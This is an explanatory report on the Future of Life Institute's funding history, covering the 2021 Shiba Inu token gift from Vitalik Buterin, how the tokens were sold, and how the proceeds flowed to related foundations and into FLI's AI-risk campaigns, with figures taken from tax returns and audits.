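# The Future of Life Institute's media and advocacy campaigns and the cryptocurrency gift behind them

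## What the Future of Life Institute is and how it was funded before 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit organisation that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). It lobbies governments, gives grants, circulates open letters, and makes or pays for films, videos and advertising. For its first seven years it was small and run mostly by volunteers. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. FLI recorded the gift at $665.9 million, nearly fifty times its total previous income. FLI released its first widely seen film before the gift, but did most of its media spending afterwards.

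### Founders, board and aims

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The same five make up the whole board in 2026, according to FLI's *Our people* page. Aguirre is president and chief executive, Tegmark is chair and Chita-Tegmark is secretary. FLI writes on its *Finances* page that its staff develop its policy positions and the board makes sure they fit the mission.

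In the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report*, Tegmark and Aguirre describe its mission as "to steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". FLI's specific aims have changed a good deal. In its early years it wanted AI safety to become a respectable research subject, and it campaigned against nuclear weapons and lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. In 2016 it helped persuade the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to divest a $1 billion pension fund from companies that make nuclear weapons. The following year it collected signatures from more than 3,700 scientists in support of a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons.

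Since 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has mainly called for limits on AI itself. In an open letter that March, it asked AI developers to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI organised, repeats that demand and adds calls for compulsory safety tests and criminal liability for executives. The declaration's backers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. "Fighting for a human future" is now the slogan on FLI's website.

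FLI divides its work into four areas:

- Policy and research covers lobbying and advice to lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations.
- Communications, which FLI used to call outreach, covers open letters, videos, a podcast and public campaigns.
- Grantmaking pays outside people and organisations.
- The futures programme uses stories, contests and scenario exercises to work out what a good future with advanced technology might look like.

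Policy has the most staff. FLI lists 20 people there, six in communications, four in futures, and seven who share operations and grants. FLI's media spending is split between communications, which covers its public campaigns, futures, which covers its story contests, and grants, which pay outside media makers.

### What a US charity has to disclose

FLI is a 501(c)(3) charity, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers organisations with charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes. Such a charity pays no federal income tax on donations, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it must stay out of campaigns for or against election candidates and may put only a limited part of its effort into lobbying for or against particular laws. It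 has much more freedom to argue for a policy in general terms, so the exact wording of a film or an advertisement can matter legally.

Most charities of this type must file a yearly public return, Form 990, with the US tax authority. It lists the charity's revenue, spending, assets and grants made, and the pay of its directors and senior staff. *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of charity returns, has FLI's figures from 2014 to 2024.

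Revenue on a Form 990 includes investment income and gains or losses on the sale of assets, as well as donations. A charity that receives tokens at one price and sells them at a lower one will therefore report less revenue than it received in gifts. Each return covers only one legal entity, so if a related organisation holds or spends the money, an outsider has to find that organisation's own return.

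For an audited financial statement, a charity prepares its accounts under standard US accounting rules, and an independent accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, available in the German parliament's lobby register, cover what FLI owns and owes, its income and spending, its expenses by function and its cash flows, with several pages of notes. An audit gives good reason to trust the totals, but it doesn't assess whether the spending did any good, and neither an audit nor a Form 990 usually gives the budget of a single film.

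### Musk, the grantmakers and the small donors

FLI's first large sum came from Elon Musk. In January 2015, FLI brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for a conference on the future of AI, which Tallinn alone paid for. Musk then decided to give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Galef (2015) announced the gift on 22 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers applied for a total of $105 million, and in July FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7.1 million.

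Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, wrote that the plan was to hand out $6 million of Musk's money in that round. It added $1,186,000 of its own, and the two sums roughly match the total. The largest award was $1.5 million to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) confirms this award, describing a £1 million grant from FLI funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy. In a second round in 2018, FLI gave $2 million from Musk to ten more teams.

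FLI now refuses donations from AI companies and lists Musk's SpaceXAI as an example on its finances page. Musk's $10 million gift was personal, and he made it some months before helping to found OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy was the steadiest of FLI's institutional funders and lists six grants to it, totaling $1,912,000. After funding research in 2015, it gave smaller sums for general running costs, including $250,000 that Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, describes as spread over two years. In *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, Open Philanthropy explained an early grant of $100,000, praising FLI's past work but admitting to "some reservations about FLI's current plans". The last of the six grants, $176,000 in 2020, is the most relevant to media because it was meant to support educational materials about the risks of advanced AI. *Future of Life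 Institute*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, also lists $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, some of which may have arrived after 2020.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had many small donors, but they cannot have supplied much of its money. FLI counted 103 donations in 2015. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) records 143 donations for 2016, when donations totaled $3.3 million, and only eight donors gave $5,000 or more. The remaining 135 or so gifts, even at just under $5,000 each, would have totaled less than $700,000. FLI's current statement that it has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014 is therefore weak evidence of a broad financial base.

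The tax returns show how small all this was:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
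| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

FLI's revenue never passed $3.3 million in a year and totaled about $13.5 million over the seven years. It fell by four-fifths in 2020, probably because the research rounds that Musk paid for were largely over. If FLI booked all of Open Philanthropy's $176,000 in 2020, that money made up more than a third of the year's income. For comparison, FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025.

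The table's figures for 2015 do not match FLI's own account. FLI reported spending $2.9 million that year, but its return shows $1.7 million, and the revenue on the return does not include Musk's $10 million. The likely explanation is that the money went through a donor-advised fund. In its 2015 report, FLI thanks the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing such a fund for its grants. A donor-advised fund is an account at another charity, which legally owns the money and pays it out on the adviser's recommendation. Grants can therefore go straight to a university without entering the adviser's books. If that is what happened, the 2015 return understates how much money FLI was steering. The two sets of figures are close from 2016 to 2018.

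The returns also list no pay for any director and no wages before 2021. FLI had "a very small group of full-time employees", according to its 2016 report, so it must have entered their pay under another heading, perhaps as contractor fees. Volunteers did much of the other work, including translating the website.

### Slaughterbots came before the gift

FLI initially spent very little on media. Outreach made up 3 per cent of its spending in 2015 and 7 per cent in 2016, when its main production was a short video on nuclear weapons made with the YouTube channel MinutePhysics. In 2017 the share rose to 26 per cent, or about half a million dollars, spent mainly on the website and educational videos.

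The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film in which small, cheap drones hunt and kill people, with Stuart Russell, an AI professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell showed it in November 2017 at a side event of a United Nations weapons meeting to support a ban. FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) estimates that the film had around 60 million views within a few months, and its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) raises the estimate to 70 million.

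Buterin's gift did not pay for any of this, because it arrived more than three years later, and the Shiba Inu token did not exist until 2020. FLI's list of 2017 donors thanked by name consisted of Musk, Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Tallinn and a few other individuals. FLI's best early evidence that a film could reach a mass audience therefore comes from a year when the whole organisation spent less than $2 million. That makes it harder to argue that FLI needed the gift to be heard, although one viral success is weak evidence for any general rule about budgets.

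*Slaughterbots* is also an early and mild case of a dual role, in which a group pays others to make media, makes its own, and campaigns for policies on the same subject. No law forbids this, and a funder that knows a subject well may choose better projects. But when one organisation has paid for a film, a video channel and an expert that all recommend the same law, viewers may take them for independent sources and give their agreement too much weight.

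In 2017 the overlap was slight. FLI had awarded Russell's research team $342,727 two years before the film, but the money was for work on teaching human values to AI systems, and the award was on a public list. Russell had also campaigned openly with FLI against autonomous weapons since 2015. FLI's budget was too small to pay for a large body of outside media until it received the cryptocurrency gift.

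### Main dates, 2014 to 2026

- March 2014: Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark, Aguirre, Krakovna and Tallinn founded FLI.
- January 2015: FLI held its Puerto Rico conference, and Musk pledged $10 million for research.
- July 2015: FLI announced grants to 37 research teams.
- January 2017: A second conference, at Asilomar in California, produced 23 principles for the development of AI.
- November 2017: Russell showed *Slaughterbots* at the United Nations meeting.
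- July 2018: FLI published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which more than 240 organisations signed, and began its second round of AI safety grants.
- 2021: Buterin gave FLI the Shiba Inu tokens. In July FLI announced a $25 million grant programme with his money, and later that year it released a sequel to *Slaughterbots*.
- 2022: FLI hired staff, reorganised, and ran its first Worldbuilding Contest, with $100,000 in prizes for detailed pictures of a good future.
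- January 2023: The Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI had withdrawn the offer once its own checks brought the paper's positions to light.
- March 2023: FLI published the open letter asking for a six-month pause.
- October 2025: FLI published its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
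- March 2026: FLI launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which more than a million people had signed by September.
- 5 November 2026: After the US midterm elections FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*, declared that "the pro-human movement is winning".

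## How the donated Shiba Inu tokens were turned into dollars

The gift that changed FLI's size came from Shiba Inu (SHIB), a token on the Ethereum network that an anonymous developer using the name Ryoshi created in August 2020. For publicity, Ryoshi sent half of all the tokens, roughly 500 trillion, to Buterin without asking him.

### Why Buterin had half the supply

Ryoshi explained the decision in a mock technical paper, the "woofpaper", with the line "There is no greatness without vulnerability". McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) report in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* that Ryoshi also reasoned that Shiba Inu would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not "rug us", meaning sell his tokens and leave everyone else with worthless ones.

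Buyers of a new token worry that its creators have kept a large stock to sell later. Shiba Inu's website described Buterin's half as "burned", or destroyed, so that everyone else, including the creators, had to buy on the open market. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens* (2021), the developers of at least two other dog-themed tokens, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, also sent him tokens. They presumably assumed that Buterin, who had about $1.3 billion in ether, Ethereum's own currency, would never bother to sell. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...*, reports that Buterin saw it as marketing. He thought the creators wanted to advertise that "Vitalik owns half our supply" and become the next Dogecoin, the original dog-themed currency.

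All of this depended on Buterin doing nothing.

### What he did in May 2021

In the two weeks before mid-May 2021, the token's price rose by nearly 900 per cent. It peaked on 10 May at $0.00003791, or about $38 per million tokens. At that price, Buterin's half had a quoted value of about $19 billion.

Buterin could not get at the tokens quickly because they were in a "cold" wallet, whose secret key is kept offline, and he had split the key between two pieces of paper. He was in Singapore under pandemic restrictions, so he bought a new laptop and had his family in Canada read out a number of about 80 digits. The wallet also held about 325,000 ether of his own, which he felt he had to move to safety first, checking the new wallet's code for bugs. In June, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he probably could have raised more by consulting traders, according to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts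 'insanely crazy' Shiba Inu story* (2021). But he had feared that the chance would vanish while he thought about it.

On 12 May Vitalik Buterin sold small batches of the three dog tokens on Uniswap, an automated exchange. The sales, together with ether he withdrew from a Uniswap pool, gave him 15,719 ether, worth about $63 million. He gave most of it to GiveWell, which recommends charities, and smaller amounts to other organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. He also sent 50.6 trillion Shiba Inu tokens to CryptoRelief, a fund that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had set up to fight COVID-19 in India.

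The price fell by about a third within a day, cutting the token's market value by nearly $4 billion. Buterin had sold only 660 billion Shiba Inu tokens, little more than a thousandth of what he held. Traders were probably reacting less to that sale than to the news that he was willing to sell and that a relief fund now had 50 trillion more tokens to sell.

Four days later Buterin destroyed most of what remained by sending 410 trillion tokens, then worth $6.7 billion, to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. In a note attached to another transaction, he promised the last tenth to a charity he had not yet chosen, which would share CryptoRelief's aim of preventing large-scale loss of life "but with a more long-term orientation". He also asked the makers of new currencies to give tokens to charities directly, because he did not want to be "a locus of power of that kind", as CoinDesk's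 *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021) quotes him.

The destruction of two-fifths of the token's supply was followed by only a brief rise in price, although the scarcity should have made the remaining tokens more expensive. Business Insider reported a jump of more than 40 per cent, to about $19.50 per million tokens, while CoinDesk reported only a small rise. Both reported that the price was back at about $16 within hours.

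The charity with the longer view turned out to be FLI. Before the gift FLI had shown Buterin what he later described, in a post that Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* (2026) quotes, as "a comprehensive roadmap" covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and to help people find out the truth. (He has since objected publicly to FLI's turn towards political campaigning.)

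The published figures account for his Shiba Inu tokens roughly as follows. The last row is a calculation that assumes he gave FLI the full promised tenth.

| What Buterin did with the tokens | Trillions of tokens | Share of his holding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sold for ether | 0.66 | 0.1% |
| Gave to CryptoRelief | 50.6 | 10% |
| Destroyed | 410 | 81% |
| Left for FLI | about 45.6 | 9% |

In 2026 Buterin recalled splitting the remainder in half between CryptoRelief and FLI. His account is roughly right about the tokens he gave away but omits the far larger number he burned.

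### Why a quoted value is not a sum of money

A token's quoted price is the price of the latest trade, which may have been tiny. Multiplying that price by a huge holding gives a figure that no buyer has offered to pay. The amount a seller can raise depends on market depth, meaning how much buyers will take, and at what prices, before the price collapses.

Uniswap makes the effect easy to calculate. Its users trade against a pool that contains two assets, and the software sets the price so that the two quantities, multiplied together, always give the same number. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000. The quoted price is $1 and the product is 1,000,000. If a charity sells 1,000 tokens into the pool, the pool then has 2,000 tokens, so it must have $500 left (2,000 × 500 = 1,000,000). The charity gets the other $500. Leaving out fees, larger and smaller sales go like this:

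| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Dollars received | Price afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $100 | $91 | $0.83 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $0.25 |
| 9,000 | $9,000 | $900 | $0.01 |

However many tokens the charity has, it can never take out more than the $1,000 the pool started with. An ordinary exchange uses a list of standing offers to buy instead of a pool, but the result is similar, because a large seller uses up the best offers first and then has to accept lower and lower ones.

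The quoted value of dog-themed tokens could be far more than they would sell for. On 12 May, Buterin also gave away 49 trillion Akita Inu tokens with a quoted value of $443 million. The Block estimated they would fetch about $5 million on Uniswap, just over 1 per cent of their quoted value.

Market depth changes over time, though. New buyers bring money, and a listing on a large exchange can make a token available to far more of them. Binance and Huobi, two of the biggest exchanges, had both listed Shiba Inu by mid-May. A seller who spreads sales over time can therefore raise much more than the market would pay on any one day, as long as demand for the token lasts.

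### What a charity can do with such a gift

Selling everything at once ends the uncertainty but brings in the least money. Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb CryptoRelief's 50 trillion tokens, and he advised the fund to sell slowly. FLI was in much the same position. After the burn, the two charities together held about a sixth of all remaining Shiba Inu tokens, so each one's sales would tend to lower the price for the other.

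Selling slowly gives buyers time to come back, but the charity risks a crash before it finishes. Anyone can also watch it sell, because a large wallet's transactions are visible on a public ledger. *Shiba Inu 'whale' wallet worth billions is scrutinized* (Regan and Kharif, 2021) describes how an unidentified holder moved $2.78 billion of Shiba Inu tokens into four other wallets in November 2021. Other owners feared a sale was coming. The price was already falling, and at one point that week it was down about 30 per cent over 24 hours.

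A private sale avoids some of this. The charity sells the tokens to a trading firm at an agreed price, and the firm resells them. The charity usually accepts less than the market price to be sure of what it will get, and outsiders can't judge whether the deal was fair. An Indian exchange director suggested that CryptoRelief pay suppliers of medical goods directly in tokens. That would have been less useful to FLI, which spends mostly on salaries, services and research.

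The last option was to keep the tokens, which would have looked like an excellent decision for a while in 2021. Shiba Inu rose through most of October and briefly overtook Dogecoin. According to Regan and Kharif's figures, it peaked on 27 October at about $87 per million tokens, a price at which 45.6 trillion tokens would have had a quoted value of around $4 billion. Eight days later, their quoted value would have been $2.1 billion. No one selling that many tokens could have got either sum, and a charity's directors would have struggled to defend keeping nearly all its wealth in a token with no earnings or assets behind it.

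The money the charities raised came from people buying a speculative token. A CryptoRelief member said publicly that the fund was looking for ways to use the money "without harming retail investors". Buterin told Fridman that for every holder who complained, ten were glad that "a fun pyramid gambling thing" had ended up doing some good. This was his impression, not a survey result, and he gave it before most of the later buyers had bought.

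### How FLI sold

There appears to be no public record of how FLI sold its tokens or through whom. FLI's 2021 announcement of what the gift would pay for and its current finances page don't mention a method, dates, an exchange or a broker. Buterin has described the result of the sale, but not how it was carried out.

FLI very likely had outside help with a sale of this size, since it had four employees in 2021, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces charities' tax returns line by line. FLI reported $78,046 in investment management fees and about $1.5 million in miscellaneous fees for services, with no separate line for a broker. A broker could still have been involved, because a trading firm that buys at a discount is paid through the price, and FLI's accounts would then include that cost in the loss on the sale.

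FLI seems to have sold most of what it sold in 2021 before the token's autumn surge. Its return reports an overall loss on asset sales for that year. In late October the token traded at several times its May price, so a charity that had waited until then to sell would probably have booked a large gain. By the end of 2022 FLI had almost no cryptocurrency left. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for that date show digital assets of $28,400.

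An outsider can check part of this on the Ethereum ledger by starting at Buterin's publicly known address and following the tokens from wallet to wallet. The trail stops being useful once the tokens reach an exchange or a trading firm, which records its customers' trades privately. The ledger also doesn't record names. The investor Aaron Brown told Regan and Kharif that with cryptocurrency the transactions are visible but the people are hidden, and that banking is the reverse.

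### From $665.9 million to about $500 million

Sources give three figures for the gift. FLI booked it at $665.9 million and had $542 million left after its losses, while Buterin remembers "roughly $500 million." These figures measure different things, and FLI's 2021 tax return shows how the first two are related.

| Item in FLI's 2021 return | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Non-cash gifts | $665,882,523 |
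| Net loss on asset sales | −$123,558,439 |
| **Non-cash gifts less the loss** | **$542,324,084** |
| Cash gifts | $4,647,936 |
| Investment income | $2,559,652 |
| **Total revenue** | **$549,531,672** |
| Expenses | −$16,065,773 |
| **Surplus for the year** | **$533,465,899** |
| Net assets at the end of 2020 | $2,360,211 |
| **Expected net assets at the end of 2021** | **$535,826,110** |
| Net assets that FLI reported | $537,063,467 |

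The last two lines differ by $1.2 million, probably because investments that FLI had not yet sold rose in value. Charities add such gains to their net assets but don't count them as revenue on this form.

The $665.9 million was the recorded value of the donated tokens, not cash. Under US accounting rules, a charity values a traded asset at the market price on the day it arrives, multiplied by the quantity, and may not discount that value even if the holding is too big to sell at that price. If FLI received 45.6 trillion tokens, the recorded value is $14.60 per million, a little below the $16 that CoinDesk reported just after the burn. This valuation did not account for the limited number of tokens the market could absorb at that price, so FLI took a loss when it sold.

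That loss was about 19 per cent of the booked value. It combines any discount that FLI accepted, the effect of its own selling on the price, and ordinary market movements after the tokens arrived. The return doesn't separate these, so it can't show whether FLI sold well.

It also doesn't prove that FLI had raised $542 million in cash by the end of 2021. At that date FLI reported $78.0 million in cash and savings, $335.0 million in securities, and $123.9 million in "other assets", which the return's main tables don't explain. Charities often put cryptocurrency under that heading. If all of it was unsold tokens, FLI had raised only about $418 million by the end of the year, and its final proceeds depended on what the rest sold for in 2022, when it lost another $90 million on asset sales of some kind. If none of it was unsold tokens, the proceeds were close to $542 million. Buterin's round figure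 of $500 million falls between the two and is a fair approximation.

His forecast was much less accurate. He had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million, between 1.5 and 4 per cent of the booked value. This was a sensible guess for a quick sale on Uniswap, and The Block's estimate for the Akita Inu tokens was proportionally even lower. But FLI raised around twenty times his upper figure, probably mostly because of new listings and a continuing supply of buyers. According to Malwa, Buterin says CryptoRelief managed a similar sale of its own half, which suggests that the market had become far deeper than he realised, not that FLI had found an unusually clever way to sell.

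Because of the error, Buterin thought he was making a much smaller gift. A gift of $25 million would have made FLI a well-funded small charity, with several times its best previous year's income. He could not adjust the gift once the real sum became clear, because he had given it unconditionally, with no legal limit on its use and no say over it. This matches the return, in which FLI classed all of its $537.1 million as free of donor restrictions.

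### The first public account of the gift

In *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021), published on 2 July, FLI said it would use the money for a "$25M multi-year grant program" to reduce existential risks, meaning events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. "Shiba Inu Grants" would support research, education and other projects. "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" would support people, from students in school summer programmes to researchers in three-year postdoctoral posts in AI safety. FLI said it would pay the grants in ordinary currency.

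The programme was fairly close to the roadmap Buterin remembers. Besides direct work on dangerous technologies, FLI wanted to support international cooperation and "positive visions" of the long-term future. It said that nationalism fed by media bias, among other things, makes catastrophe more likely. FLI did not mention advertising or campaigns for particular laws, and it spent only $209,782 on advertising and promotion in 2021.

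The newsletter and the Future of Life Institute's longer announcement both thanked Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community", but neither gave the size of the gift. The $25 million was less than 4 per cent of the value that FLI later reported for 2021. It was also at the top of the range that Buterin had expected, so a reader, especially one who knew how hard such tokens were to sell, could easily have taken it for the whole donation.

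FLI may have had a good reason to keep quiet, because a charity that is still selling harms itself by telling the market how much more is to come. But it was less neutral about the token in its announcement. FLI described the Shiba Inu community as "an experiment in decentralized spontaneous community building", the token's own promotional phrase, and credited it with a "remarkable positive impact on charities". FLI did not disclose in the announcement whether it still had tokens to sell. If it had some left, it was praising an asset whose price affected its own income.

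The total first became available in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s 2021 tax return, which FLI could not file until 2022. FLI's finances page still describes a "major unconditional contribution" without giving an amount. FLI did not immediately reply when Malwa asked about the sum in March 2026.

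## Where the money is held and who controls it

FLI began 2022 with net assets of $537.1 million and ended the year with $11.6 million. It lost more than a quarter of the money on investments and paid out most of the rest as grants. At least half of the grant money went to the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation, two new organisations that FLI's directors run. Lightcone now supplies almost all of FLI's income.

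### How $537.1 million became $11.6 million

The Future of Life Institute's accounts for 2022 give each part of the fall:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Net assets at the start of 2022 | $537,063,467 |
| Donations | +$21,898 |
| Dividends and interest | +$4,357,514 |
| Grants to charitable organisations | −$372,709,520 |
| FLI's own programmes | −$5,143,597 |
| Management and general costs | −$1,185,936 |
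| Investment losses | −$150,826,323 |
| **Net assets at the end of 2022** | **$11,577,503** |

The investment loss equalled 28 per cent of what FLI had at the start of the year. According to the 2022 return on ProPublica, $90.0 million of the loss came from selling assets for less than their recorded value. The other $60.8 million was a fall in the value of investments FLI had not sold.

Most investors lost money in 2022, but US shares fell by only about a fifth. Cryptocurrencies fell much further and probably explain part of FLI's loss, since FLI entered the year with $123.9 million of "other assets" that may have been unsold tokens. They can't explain all of it, because even if those assets had become worthless, FLI would have lost another $26.9 million on something else.

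The 2022 loss was nearly twice what FLI spent over the next three years combined. That loss and the $123.6 million FLI lost on asset sales in 2021 total $274.4 million, or 41 per cent of the value it had recorded for Buterin's tokens.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported $4.4 million in total expenditure and about $10,000 in income in its annual report for 2022, published in October 2023. The report did not mention the investment loss or the $372.7 million in grants, although it described a few small grants. FLI may have meant to count only the cost of its own activities, but its accounts list $6.3 million for programmes and management, so the two documents disagree even when the grants are excluded.

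### Which organisations received the grants

A US charity must name on its Form 990 each US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000 that year. Several commercial websites copy these lists. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page for fundraisers seeking donors, gives the amounts and purposes of 24 of FLI's grants, but wrongly dates 21 of them to 2025 and three to 2024.

Grantable, a similar website, helps identify the right years. It counts three grants in 2021, five in 2022, four in 2023 and 12 in 2024. Twelve of Kindora's grants match FLI's 2024 return, and the three with the earlier date fit 2021, which leaves nine for 2022 and 2023. Four of the nine add up to $8.94 million, the total Grantable's figures imply for 2023, so the other five should belong to 2022. The two largest recipients also reported receiving exactly these sums in 2022.

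| Recipient in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,025,000 |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 |
| No recipient found | $180,871,303 |
| **Total grants** | **$372,709,520** |

Excluding grants to the two related organisations leaves about $185 million. The three smaller grants account for $4.2 million of that, and the remaining $180.9 million, almost half of the total granted, can't be traced from these lists.

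The money may have gone abroad. Charities report foreign grants on a different schedule, which gives the region and the amount but not the recipient's name. FLI made $1.05 million of foreign grants in 2024, and neither Kindora nor Grantable includes them. A much larger foreign grant in 2022 would be missing in the same way. The lists could also be incomplete. The first place to check is the full 2022 return, where Schedule F covers foreign grants and Schedule R names related organisations.

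The outside recipients whose names are known had little in common. Improve the News received money to improve "the informational ecosystem", and the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance received money to launch Wise Ancestors, a project to conserve biodiversity. Good Ventures, which had once helped fund FLI, received a contribution towards a fellowship programme for machine learning researchers.

FLI's annual report also shows grants that are not on the 2022 list, including $1 million for the Foresight Institute, which promotes new technologies, $450,000 for the University of California, Berkeley, and $170,000 for a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters. FLI describes each sum as an "amount recommended", the usual wording for a donor-advised fund. FLI had put $10 million into the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, if the redating is right, and probably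 paid these grants from there. The grants are far too small to account for the missing $180.9 million.

### The Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation

Lightcone is a Nevada charity that FLI established in 2022. (Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, is a different organisation.) Its first tax return, republished on Siviq from the tax authority's data, lists donations only from related organisations, and their total matches FLI's grant to the dollar. Lightcone received $112.6 million of this in listed securities and the other $50 million presumably in cash.

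Lightcone had no employees. It earned $0.8 million, lost $5.6 million on its investments and gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to set up a donor-advised fund of its own. It finished the year with $147.7 million, nearly 13 times as much as FLI had left.

Lightcone's four directors in 2022 were Tegmark as president, Aguirre as secretary, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, and Tallinn. All four also sat on FLI's board, whose only other member was Krakovna. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, and Lightcone disclosed the family relationship. It counted only one of the four as independent under the form's rules, which exclude anyone who draws a salary from the charity or a related organisation.

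The people who asked Lightcone for money on FLI's behalf also decided whether Lightcone would give it. According to FLI's audited accounts for 2025, Aguirre, its chief executive, was still a Lightcone director at the end of that year. He also sat on the boards of the Future of Life Foundation and five other nonprofits, including Wise Ancestors and sister organisations in Europe and Asia.

The Future of Life Foundation is in Campbell, California, and its stated aim is to develop and support institutions that reduce extreme risks from technology. Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*, a profile in another charity database, lists Aguirre as president and Chita-Tegmark as treasurer. The foundation had no employees and spent nothing in 2022, keeping its $25.0 million for work that was due to begin the next year. By the end of 2025, it owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other costs that FLI had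 paid on its behalf.

FLI created the Future of Life Foundation, but on its 2024 return, also on Siviq, FLI gives its mission as "to support the Future of Life Foundation". Lightcone has the same purpose. FLI and Lightcone are both "supporting organisations", which the tax authority recognises as public charities because of their ties to another charity. Here, the tie is that the same people make up most of each board.

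FLI's status as a supporting organisation probably matters a good deal to it. A US charity counts as a private foundation unless it can show broad public support or qualify as a public charity in some other way. A private foundation has to pay out about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, owes tax on its investment income, and can do almost no lobbying. FLI would struggle to show broad support because it gets nearly all its money from one source. As a supporting organisation, it can rely on Lightcone's money and still lobby.

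An organization can have ordinary reasons for keeping a reserve in a separate charity. FLI campaigns against some very rich companies, and if one of them sued FLI and won, it could normally collect from FLI's assets but not Lightcone's. A separate charity can also fund several groups without running any of them. The disadvantage is that outsiders have to know Lightcone exists before they can look for its tax return, and FLI's finances page doesn't mention Lightcone.

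### What FLI has spent since

The totals for the next three years come from the 2025 audit and from Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Donations from Lightcone | $4,250,000 | $21,050,000 | $45,197,838 |
| Donations from everyone else | $624,714 | $86,620 | $36,821 |
| Grants made | $9,199,231 | $7,262,618 | $26,723,738 |
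| FLI's own programmes | $6,099,006 | $8,583,468 | $17,599,618 |
| Management and general costs | $1,019,475 | $1,552,965 | $1,868,406 |
| **Total spending** | **$16,317,712** | **$17,399,051** | **$46,191,762** |
| Net assets at year end | $1,207,674 | $5,088,435 | $4,277,841 |

(The audited statements for 2023 and 2024 don't name Lightcone as the donor. They record gifts of investments worth $4.25 million and $21.05 million, the same amounts as two grants to FLI on Kindora's list for Lightcone.)

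FLI's spending in 2023 included a $6.5 million grant to Lightcone, an organisation with mostly the same directors. Lightcone gave FLI $4.25 million in the same year. Without the grant to Lightcone, FLI spent $9.8 million in 2023. Measured from that level, its spending grew by about three-quarters in 2024 and was nearly five times as high by 2025. With the grant included, the growth in 2024 was 7 per cent.

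Most of the increase in 2025 came from grants, which rose by $19.5 million. The auditors don't list the recipients, but their note on dealings with related organisations includes no grants from FLI to any of them, so the $26.7 million probably went to outside groups. FLI's 2025 tax return should list the US recipients. FLI also doubled the budget for its own programmes, of which $5.8 million was for marketing and communications.

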